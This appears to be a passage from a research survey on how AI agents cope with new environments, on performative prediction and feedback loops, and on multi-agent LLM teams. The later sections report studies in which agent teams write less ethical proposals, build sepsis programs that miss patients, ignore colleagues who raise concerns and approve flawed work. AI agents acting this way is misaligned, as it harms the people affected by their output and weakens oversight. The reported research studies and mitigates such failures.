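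In Overcooked, the two-stage agents had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens, none of which they had trained in. They also beat the cross-environment agents in another 100 held-out kitchens, where the single-kitchen methods failed again. With 73 human participants, they scored significantly higher than all five other methods tested. E3T, which had scored best with people in the earlier work, was not one of the five, so the study does not show whether the two-stage agents would beat it.

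Varied partners account for only part of the gain, since removing the prediction task clearly lowered the scores. The agents also seemed to use what they had learned about partners. In one situation, an agent holding an onion put it in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled. If the partner was poorly trained, the agent more often walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The two-stage method needs more training in total because developers have to train the partners first.

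#### Whether varied layouts prevent private conventions

Jha and colleagues conclude that self-play can prepare agents for unfamiliar partners if the environment varies enough. In the follow-up, agents trained this way still formed conventions. In the foraging game, their performance dropped with new partners even at familiar locations. In the ring-shaped kitchen, some of them carried onions clockwise and others counterclockwise.

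It also measured how differently eight agents act in the same situations, where 0 means they all act alike. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, the measure was 0.30 for agents trained across many layouts and 0.31 for self-play agents trained in one. Training on varied layouts therefore hardly reduced the differences between training runs. Different actions can still be compatible, so this measure alone does not show that the agents would fail together.

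Differences between the games may explain part of the disagreement. In the foraging game, two copies of an agent can succeed in every layout by always going to the upper goal. That rule is a private convention, and moving the goals does not remove it. In the game with the green squares, that rule would send both copies to the same square, where they would earn nothing, so the copies have to act on a difference between them, such as their positions.

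A result from Jha and colleagues also suggests that varied layouts have limits. When they added a second pair of squares, so that four arrangements earned points instead of two, the cross-environment agents' score with new partners fell from 0.93 to 0.40, though it was still better than the other methods' scores. The game may have been harder to learn, but the drop could also have occurred because each additional solution gave the agents another convention to disagree about. Varied layouts seem to remove conventions tied to particular places but not those that work everywhere.

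### Teams of language models in new domains

LLM agents might depend less on the environment they were set up for because they can read a description of a new task. Jang and Kim (2026) tested this in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* using adaptive multi-agent systems, in which an algorithm chooses each agent's role and which agents send messages to which. The algorithm tunes only the team, using at most 100 example questions, and the model's weights stay fixed.

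So and colleagues tuned teams on each of six domains and tested them on all six. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, for one tuning algorithm and a small open model:

| Team tuned on | Legal | Science | Math | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 63.5 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Science | 61.8 | 38.9 | 62.8 | 47.5 |
| Common sense | 0.6 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 72.5 |
| All six domains | 60.2 | 41.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |

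The team tuned on common-sense questions, which all have yes-or-no answers, did very badly on other kinds of questions because it kept answering yes or no when a question needed a number or a choice between options. By contrast, the team tuned on legal questions answered science questions slightly better than the team tuned on science.

So and colleagues argue that successes like this can hide a breakdown in how the agents work together, which they call illusory coordination. In one case, an agent assigned to extract legal text tried to do a physics calculation. In a second case, an agent meant to check another agent's answer ignored it and solved the problem again. The final answer can still be right, because each agent runs a model that could have solved the problem alone.

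To measure this, they turn each agent's role description and output into vectors and compute

$$R_i=S_{1,i}\,(1-S_{2,i}),$$

where $S_{1,i}$ is the similarity between agent $i$'s role and its output, and $S_{2,i}$ is the average similarity between its output and the other agents' outputs. When the legal team moved to science, the average of this score fell to 22% of its value on legal questions. A second measure, based on whether a model judged the messages between agents to be useful, turned negative.

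The first measure somewhat exaggerates the breakdown. A role written in legal terms will resemble a physics answer less than a legal one, even if the agent is doing its job. If all the agents reach the same correct answer, $S_{2,i}$ rises and the score falls. Both measures were almost uncorrelated with accuracy, which So and colleagues take as evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to coordination. It could also mean that the measures do not capture coordination well.

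A more direct experiment replaced one part of a team at a time. Using roles tuned on another domain lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, while using another domain's connections lowered it by 1.2. The roles therefore seem to hold most of what is specific to a domain. Replacing the connections had a larger effect on questions that require combining facts from several documents, lowering accuracy by 5.4 points.

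Tuning on a mixture of all six domains worked well with this model, as the last row of the table shows. With a second model, Qwen3-30B, the same method gave 70% on legal questions but only 6% on science and 7% on math. Mixed tuning may be unreliable with a hundred examples or fewer.

#### One agent with everyone's tools

The available tools are also part of the environment. Most benchmarks give an agent only the tools that suit the task, such as a terminal for programming. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) instead gave ten models the tools from seven benchmarks at once, so the models had to work out which tools each task needed. Each agent worked alone, so changes in its score could not be due to its partners or the number of agents.

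Most models lost between 10% and 30% of their average score. GPT-5 fell from 60.9 to 47.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 48.4 to 45.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop on a single benchmark, from 61.3 to 24.0 on mathematical reasoning. These models date from 2025, and the drop may well be different for newer ones.

The extra tools sometimes helped. On a set of difficult web searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.2 to 23.1. Li and colleagues found that agents used tools from other benchmarks to look things up. In one example, an agent searched a catalog of AI models directly, whereas an agent with only web search needed six rounds of queries and found less detail. A new environment can therefore raise a score if it offers a better way to do the task.

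### Warehouse floors and cities

Amazon operates hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots on floors with many different layouts. In *DeepFleet* (2025), its robotics division trained four models on records of the robots' movements and tested them on a week of data from seven floors excluded from training. Each model predicted a minute of traffic at a time. One measure of success was how accurately it reproduced congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way.

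The best model was off by 3.4%. It predicts each robot's next action from the 30 nearest robots and the nearest objects and floor markers, all described relative to that robot. The worst model was off by 187%, although it had nine times as many parameters. It treats the whole floor as an image and learns a separate code for each position in it.

This fits the idea that a model can become tied to particular places, but there are other explanations. A third model also uses absolute positions and was off by only 9.6%. Amazon mainly blames the image format, in which each robot is a single pixel. The models also had different amounts of training data. Amazon does not report their errors on familiar floors, so it is unclear how much of any error came from the change of floor. The results are also only for predicting traffic, which is easier to test safely than controlling it.

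*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured control of a car, though in a simulator built from real maps and traffic records. A policy that had learned from human driving in Boston reached its goal in 42% of test scenarios in Singapore. It left the road in 36% of scenarios and hit another vehicle in 4%, and a few runs included both. In most of the other failures, the car ran out of time.

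The change of city explains only part of the Boston policy's failures in Singapore, where it succeeded 42% of the time. A policy trained in the same way on Singapore drivers succeeded only 55% of the time there, so training on Boston drivers instead lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points. The remaining failures occurred because both policies had learned too little from a few thousand short recordings.

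Wang and colleagues then let copies of the Boston policy practice together on Singapore's map, with a penalty for straying too far from the original policy's human-like driving. This required the map and rough information such as speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings from Singapore. Success rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on how much human-likeness the developer was willing to give up. The same kind of practice on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore, so the benefit came largely from practicing on Singapore's map.

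Traffic in Singapore keeps left. On the narrow road, which side to drive on depended on the other drivers' habits, but here it is also part of the environment, because the map gives each lane a direction. The map doesn't include other local habits, such as how readily drivers let someone merge. Every moving car in the main tests ran the learned policy, so those tests could not show how the cars would cope with Singapore's drivers.

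### Domain randomization

Domain randomization means training in many randomly varied versions of an environment, in the hope that some will be similar enough to the real one. Roboticists used it for single robots long before Jha and colleagues randomized kitchens. Roboticists typically vary the look of a scene or physical properties such as friction.

Training in more varied environments usually improves performance in unfamiliar ones more than adding data from the same environments. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026), a model that predicts traffic did better on an unfamiliar dataset after training on 63,000 scenarios from varied places than after training on 200,000 from one place. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues found the same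 for teams that learn from recorded play, including simulated warehouse robots. Adding new warehouses to the training set improved performance in unseen ones, while adding more recordings from the same warehouses did not. The warehouses differed in the number of robots as well as in layout, so the improvement is not due to the environment alone.

Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a policy can lose in a new task $z$ compared with the best policy for it:

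$$\text{loss}(z)\le\varepsilon+2L\min_i d(z_i,z).$$

Here $d$ is a distance between tasks, the $z_i$ are the training tasks, and $\varepsilon$ is the trained policy's largest shortfall from the best score on any of them. The constant $L$ limits how fast any policy's score can change with distance. To see why the bound holds, note that the best policy for the new task would score at most $Ld$ lower on the nearest training task. The trained policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on that training task, and moving it to the new task lowers its score by at most another $Ld$.

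The bound supports training on tasks close to those expected in use, but it is of little use when the layout changes. The distance that Hidaoui and colleagues suggest depends on the single situation in which two tasks differ most. Moving one wall turns a step that always succeeds into one that always fails, so two warehouses that differ only in that wall are almost as far apart as this measure allows. Hidaoui and colleagues also warn that scores may not change smoothly when the structure of a task changes abruptly.

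Randomization can also lower an agent's reward when the agent cannot tell which version of the environment it is in. Suppose driving fast gives a reward of 1 on a dry road and −1 on ice, while driving slowly gives 0.6 on either. If half the training roads are icy and the agent cannot tell which ones, it learns to drive slowly everywhere. If only 1% of real roads are icy, driving fast would average 0.98, so the agent loses an average of 0.38 per trip. An agent that could test its grip by braking briefly would avoid most of this loss.

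Further training in the real environment can recover some of the lost performance, but it can also undo the benefit of training in varied environments. When Jha and colleagues trained their agents further in one standard kitchen, the agents improved there but got worse in the 100 new kitchens.

Performance can fall quickly outside the range of the training environments. In *FlickerFusion*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2024) trained agents with varying numbers of teammates, opponents and obstacles. The agents' scores dropped sharply when a test had more of these than any training episode. As a remedy, they hide just enough randomly chosen objects of each kind from each agent at every step that the agent never sees more than it did in training. This works when a test has more objects of the same kinds, but not when it has a new kind.

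Developers can easily widen the range of quantities such as friction or the position of a pot, but they also have to think of everything that might vary. Even an automated search for hard environments can only find those that its generator can produce; for example, none of the $10^{17}$ kitchens contains a tomato.

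## Deployments that change their own environment

In an endogenous shift, the conditions of use change because the system is in use. This makes the shift hard to test for before deployment. A developer can inspect a warehouse before installing robots in it, but cannot observe how people will react to the robots until they are deployed.

### Route advice

Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between two roads. Road A takes $10+0.03x$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it, and Road B always takes 30. At first, 200 drivers use Road A, which takes 16 minutes. An app then moves 10 drivers from Road B to Road A. Road A now takes 16.3 minutes, so each of the 10 saves almost 14 minutes. If the app instead moves all 800 drivers from Road B, Road A takes 40 minutes, and every driver would have been faster on Road B.

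With 667 drivers on A, both roads take 30 minutes and nobody gains by switching. But the average trip took 27.2 minutes before the app existed, so the drivers as a group are worse off. The average is lowest, at 26.7 minutes, with 333 drivers on A. To keep it there, the app would have to send 667 people along B even though each could save about 10 minutes by taking A. *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (2024) looks for ways to motivate some users to accept longer trips.

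*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from real navigation services. As more drivers followed the advice, traffic converged on fewer roads. When everyone followed it, the diversity of routes was up to 14% lower than when everyone ignored it. The services reduced CO₂ emissions when few drivers used them, but past a certain level of adoption the benefit shrank and in some cases reversed.

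### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the standard model of such feedback. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a predictive model, and let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data that appear once that model is in use. With a loss $\ell$, such as squared error, the performative risk is

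$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model $\theta_S$ has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_S=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A developer has no reason to retrain a stable model, because retraining would return the same one. A different model might still do better, since deploying it would produce different data.

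Suppose a website forecasts whether new restaurants will survive their first year, and customers and lenders react to the forecast. If the forecast is $f$, the true chance of survival is $0.5+0.8(f-0.5)$. A forecast of 90% leads to a true chance of 82%, so the developer retrains and forecasts 82%. The true chance then falls to about 76%, and further retraining moves the forecast toward 50%, the only stable value.

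A forecast of 50% matches the true chance exactly, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. The original forecast of 90% had an error of 0.154. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar example, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

But minimizing the performative risk would not necessarily help the restaurants. The two optimal forecasts are 0% and 100%, each with an error of 0.10. A developer who cared only about accuracy could therefore forecast that every restaurant will close, and nine out of ten would then close.

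### When retraining converges

The usual response to distribution shift is to retrain on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data: the most that the distribution can move per unit of change in the model. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
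- $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss: the most that its gradient can change per unit of change in the data or the model.
- $\gamma$ is the strong convexity of the loss, a lower limit on how sharply it curves. With a large $\gamma$, a small change in the data moves the best model only slightly.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

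The app on the two roads shows how this works. Suppose it publishes a forecast $\theta$ of the travel time on Road A. At a forecast of 30 minutes, 667 drivers take that road, and every minute less attracts 20 more. The actual travel time is then

$$30-0.6(\theta-30).$$

For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is below 1. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.6. The first forecast is 16 minutes, the trip time before the release. That forecast brings 947 drivers to Road A, and the trip then takes 38.4 minutes. The next forecasts are 38.4, 25.0, 33.0 and 28.2 minutes, and the sequence converges to 30 minutes.

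Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not smooth, if it is not strongly convex, or if the data changes too much in response to the deployed model.

### Several learners

Most cities have more than one navigation app. In Narang, Faulkner and colleagues' *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022), each learner's data depend on the models of all the learners. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the sensitivity of learner $i$'s data to all the models together, and $\beta_i$ is the smoothness of its loss, joint retraining converges if

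$$\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i\beta_i}{\gamma}\right)^2}<1.$$

Suppose two apps forecast the time on Road A, and each attracts 20 drivers for every minute it takes off its forecast. Either app alone would converge, as before. With both in use, the left-hand side is 1.2. The first forecast of 16 minutes now brings all 1,000 drivers to Road A, which takes 40. A forecast of 40 leaves 267 drivers, and the trip takes 18 minutes. A forecast of 18 brings everyone back. From then on, the forecasts alternate between 18 and 40, and each is wrong by 22 minutes. Each developer could have tested its own app without finding a problem. (A single app with twice the influence would cause the same cycle.)

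*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that predict the same outcome and adjust their models step by step, such as hedge funds forecasting a price that their own trades move. If the steps are small enough, the learners converge to models that are both stable and optimal. But for any fixed step size, the forecasts can become chaotic once the learners' combined influence is large enough, so that tiny differences in the starting models lead to very different forecasts later. In some cases, adding learners is enough to cause this.

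Even when several learners converge, they may miss out on gains. Narang and colleagues simulated two ride-hailing platforms using data on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. Repeated retraining, which ignores how a platform's own prices affect demand, achieved 83% of the best joint result for the platforms. Platforms that took this effect into account achieved 90%. The simulation relied on an assumed response of demand to prices. The percentages measure only the platforms' revenue, less a small penalty, and passengers might prefer the outcome with lower revenue.

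### Whether retraining on fresh data is enough

If people react weakly to forecasts, as with one app on the two roads, retraining on fresh data is enough to make the forecasts settle. But the result can still be poor. The stable forecast of 30 minutes is exactly right, so its performative risk is zero, which makes it optimal too. Yet the average trip is 2.8 minutes longer than before the app, because the loss measures forecast accuracy and not drivers' time.

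#### Using older data

If the forecasts cycle, keeping older data can help. Suppose both apps forecast the average of all the times measured so far, including the original 16 minutes. Their forecasts are then 16, 28, 29.5 and 29.8, and the cycle disappears. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining can converge for a broader class of problems when it reuses data from earlier rounds.

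Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose all drivers take Road A if its forecast travel time is below 30 minutes and Road B otherwise. Road A takes 40 minutes when everyone uses it and 10 when it is empty, so any forecast below 30 is too low and any other is too high. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) retrain on the accumulated data in each round, then choose at random among all the resulting models. For a strongly convex loss, as in this example, the mixture becomes stable however people react, meaning that no single model would have had a lower loss on the data that the mixture produced. The result extends to several learners.

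This guarantee does not ensure accurate forecasts or short trips. With the all-or-nothing drivers, the average of past times stays close to 30 minutes, since Road A takes 40 minutes on two days out of three and 10 on the third. No other constant forecast would have a lower squared error on those data, but this one is wrong by about 10 or 20 minutes every day. The average trip takes 36.7 minutes, which is longer than if the app had told everyone to use Road B.

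#### Damping the feedback

A developer can also weaken the loop directly by penalizing large predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, treats the average outcome as a baseline that does not depend on the model plus $b$ times the model's prediction. Retraining with squared error then converges only if $b$ is between −1 and 1. In the example, $b$ is −0.6 with one app and −1.2 with two. Adding a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction replaces $b$ in this condition with $b/(1+\delta)$, so a large enough $\delta$ makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is.

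The penalty also biases the predictions. With $\delta=0.5$, the two apps settle on a forecast of 24.4 minutes for a trip that takes 36.7. Hardt shows how to correct for this by estimating $b$, which takes only two rounds of retraining. The single app's first three forecasts were 16, 38.4 and 25.0, so the second change divided by the first is −13.4/22.4, or −0.6. The stable forecast is then $(38.4+0.6\times16)/1.6=30$, and the developer can use it at once. This calculation fails if traffic also changes for other reasons between rounds.

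#### Outside changes

In practice, traffic usually does change for other reasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both sources of change by writing the data at time $t$ as

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)D(\theta)+\alpha_tP_t,$$

where $P_t$ is a distribution that does not react to the model and $\alpha_t$ is its share. The unreactive share weakens the feedback. If it is always a quarter, the two apps' factor falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and retraining no longer cycles. But the stable forecast now moves whenever $P_t$ does, and retraining on the latest data keeps up only if $P_t$ changes slowly.

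The two kinds of shift therefore call for different uses of old data. Averaging over 100 days would stop the apps from cycling, but after a lane closure the first new measurement would count for only 1% of the forecast. An app that used only the latest day would adjust to the closure at once but might start cycling. A developer who sees performance fall needs to know which kind of shift caused it before choosing how much old data to use.

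LLMs can enter similar loops. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes self-evolving systems in which each update to the model can change the data for the next update. Hardt notes that repeatedly training a model on its own text can degrade the model, but that fresh or accumulated real data can prevent this.

### The 2010 Flash Crash

Some feedback loops run too fast for retraining to help. On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth over $4 billion. According to the regulators' report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. This rule makes sense if high volume means there are many buyers.

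The program's own sales helped to break that connection. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, bought many of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone called for the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a press account reposted on a blog, reports that the fast traders' selling caused the fund's program to sell faster.

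The loop was probably only part of the cause. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, found no single cause and pointed out that traders were already nervous about Europe and buyers were scarce. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' explanation did not convince everyone in the industry. The program followed a fixed rule, but a learned policy that used volume in the same way would have been open to the same feedback. Testing such a policy on past trading records would not have revealed the problem, because recorded volume cannot react to new sales.

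### A town economy of language-model agents

A simulation can reveal such loops if its participants react realistically. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 LLM agents in a simulated town based on Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked, shopped and ran businesses, and owners could change prices and wages. Regmi and colleagues then compared two-week runs with few and many tourists:

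| Outcome | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales, out of 762 | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

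In a real town, such a boom would normally push up prices and wages, but here the businesses kept the extra money. Similarly, when 20 randomly chosen agents got a gift of 5,000 rupees, they spent only 3% to 4% of it in the following two weeks, compared with 20% to 50% in studies of real households.

Agents used the price-setting tool in only about 18 of roughly 28,000 tool calls, but prices were also sticky by design. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, and Regmi and colleagues do not conclude that the agents were irrational. The experiment covered one town, with at most nine random seeds per condition, and did not test whether a prompt reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the result.

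A developer who tested pricing software in this town would see almost no reaction from other businesses and could badly underestimate the feedback in a real market. A short test could also make the distribution of wealth look fixed, because after two weeks the agents' wealth ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with their starting ranking. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and to 0.75 after 26, although the last figure comes from a single run.

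The town's economy also depended on which model ran the agents. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues compared, and median wealth fell by 23%. Some of this may reflect failed tool calls rather than different economic choices, because gpt-oss-20b's attempts to use the economic tools failed about twice as often.

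## From single agents to teams, and from team training to other tasks

Developers mostly train and test a language model's behavior one agent at a time. A customer may then run nine copies of the model as a team, with a manager that divides up the work. The weights are the same, but each copy now interacts with eight others and works on only part of the task.

Agents that behave well individually may not behave well as a team. The argument that a team should be at least as reluctant as a single agent to plan a fraud, and might also catch its members' mistakes, assumes that each agent sees enough of the task to recognize a harmful result, treats that result as its responsibility, and corrects other agents that go wrong. It also assumes that the agents' instructions are compatible. Experiments published in 2026 found cases where these assumptions fail.

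### The gap between one agent and a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organizations", which are teams of agents with different roles and a common goal. In ten of the tasks, which are based on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client. One client is a regional bank that wants higher profits, a goal that had led the lender Countrywide into discriminatory lending and a settlement of more than $300 million. In the other two tasks, the agents write software that recommends news articles or decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

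A language model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, so the "ethics score" measures adherence to a developer's specification. Shen and colleagues treat that as a minimum standard and do not claim to measure whether the conduct is ethical in any broader sense. For the software, they ran the finished programs on new data and counted the misinformation the programs recommended or the sepsis cases they missed.

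On the consultancy tasks, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than organizations running the same model, which is almost half of the scale's range. The organizations scored much higher for business value. Some of the ethics gap comes from refusals, because a refusal gets a perfect ethics score and single agents refused more often. With refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a request to grow a social media company, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 for ethics and organizations averaged 3.41.

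A model that grades ethics might reward cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out, without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents 0.72 and organizations 0.38, while the model gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The model may exaggerate the gap a little, but people saw it too. The raters were crowdworkers, so their ratings are weak evidence of how experts in ethics or law would judge the proposals.

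The gap also depends on the model. These are the differences in ethics score between one agent and an organization, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and organizations on two kinds of task. On the recommender, its single agents and organizations improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. The two GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested mostly had none, though GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics even when it worked alone, so a team's score had little room to fall.

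### What each agent sees

When a manager splits up a task, it also splits up the information about that task. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without raising any. Single agents always saw the whole request and always reasoned explicitly about ethics.

The same loss is easier to count in the software. In 30 of 50 runs, a single agent built a recommender that combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters. Organizations almost never added safeguards, and in 37 of 50 runs they built a recommender that relied on a language model alone. A plausible reason is that none of the subtasks included "keep out misinformation", and Shen and colleagues found that agents tended to drop whatever their subtask did not mention.

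Dividing the work also helped the organizations earn their higher business scores. On the sepsis task, they tried a wider range of methods, while single agents mostly settled for a simple prompt. A wider search will find more ways to cut costs, including some that a single agent would have overlooked or rejected.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the structure. Role-play alone does not explain the gap, because the single agent was also given the list of roles and asked to simulate a discussion among them.

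### Responsibility for the result

An agent can know that a result is harmful and still do nothing about it because someone else is in charge. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of one manager and eight coders. The manager splits the job into eight modules and gives one to each coder, and the coders cannot message each other.

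Their main task is a version of the sepsis problem. The program must decide whom to treat among 100 patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. Treatment costs \$4,000, sending a patient home costs \$500, and a missed case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program must catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most \$1,000 per patient, but no program can do both. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least \$1,445 per patient, while the budget pays for treating only 14 patients, or half of those with sepsis. The agents know both goals and must choose between them.

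Srinivasan and colleagues compare the team with a single agent's choice. The table shows how many percentage points the team fell short in the share of sepsis cases caught and in the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Each figure is an average over about 30 runs.

| Model | Sepsis task | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
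| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a gap of 59 points, which means that the team missed about 16 more of the 28 patients than a single agent did. Yet the same model had the smallest gap on the recommender, so a developer who tested only the recommender would have chosen the worst of the five for the sepsis team. Although the gap nearly disappeared in Opus 4.5, this was therefore not the start of a steady improvement.

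Like Shen and colleagues, Srinivasan and colleagues measure how closely agents follow what a developer intended. They also ran the ten consultancy tasks, scored them using Claude's constitution, and confirmed the gap for Opus 4.1. On the software tasks, their standard is how a single agent behaves after Anthropic's training. A hospital that cared most about its budget might prefer the team's program, although few people would call it safer.

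#### Testing, discovering and fixing

To find out what the teams did differently, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every transcript of the sepsis runs. It checked whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any discovered that the program was missing patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams ran such a test less often than single agents did, even though any of a team's nine agents could have run it. The teams also discovered the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Some agents explained the problem away or left it to another agent.

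These three behaviors statistically account for most of the gap. Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference was about 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but it is a correlation, and the model that read the transcripts already knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its judgments. The explanation fits the recommender less well. Teams showed the same habits there, but the habits consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

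Developers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks. An agent that rewrites its colleagues' code whenever it disagrees with them would create a different hazard. Each coder in the sepsis team had arguably done its job, but none was assigned to check whether patients would die.

#### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues then tested several changes to the teams. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. The most helpful change was making one coder the safety lead, who had to check the finished system and was allowed to change any file.

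| Change to the sepsis team | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, discovery and fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant and came mostly from Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The document did not lead to more testing, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious about its own module. The lead and the document together brought every model's sepsis team back to the range of a single agent. On the recommender, teams with both came within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. In the consultancy with Opus 4.1, a separate ethics lead alone raised the team above a single agent.

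The safety lead's success supports the diagnosis, since the same duty had little effect when all the agents shared it and a large effect when one agent held it. It also means that the best remedy is to restore something like the single agent, which sees the whole task and has nobody else to rely on. All the teams ran Claude models, so it is not yet known whether a safety lead works as well with models from other developers.

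### Whether colleagues correct one another

Suppose an agent refuses a certain request 30% of the time. If it works alone, the client gets no proposal in 30% of cases. In a team of ten such agents, where the others carry on when some refuse, the client gets no proposal only if all ten refuse. If they decide independently, that happens about 6 times in a million. Copies of one model tend to decide alike, so the true figure is higher, but it can't exceed 30%.

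The consultancies of Shen and colleagues worked much like this. When some agents raised ethical concerns or declined to take part, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The agent that assembled the final proposal heard mostly from agents that had complied with the request.

In the software teams, the problem was that agents deferred to each other. One agent planned an evaluation method that favored misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced ranking method, but approved the plan without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests and approved the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tried three ways of organizing reviews, with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system, and none reliably solved the problem. A reviewer that checks one module at a time sees as little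 of the whole system as the coder who wrote the module.

#### Hidden profiles

Correction also requires an agent with an important fact to mention it and the others to listen. Anthropic tested this with hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists have long used with people. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all know favor the worse option, but each agent also knows some facts that the others don't, and together these would reverse the decision. The agents discuss the choice and then vote.

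A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. In groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models. Four agents tossing coins would do so 31% of the time, since a majority takes at least three of the four votes. Most of the models therefore did about as well after discussion as they would have by guessing.

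Human groups make the same mistake. They talk about what everyone already knows, and members with contrary facts keep quiet or give up once a consensus has formed. Trusting colleagues more would not be enough to fix this, because agents that did so would be easier to fool in Anthropic's test with the lying scout.

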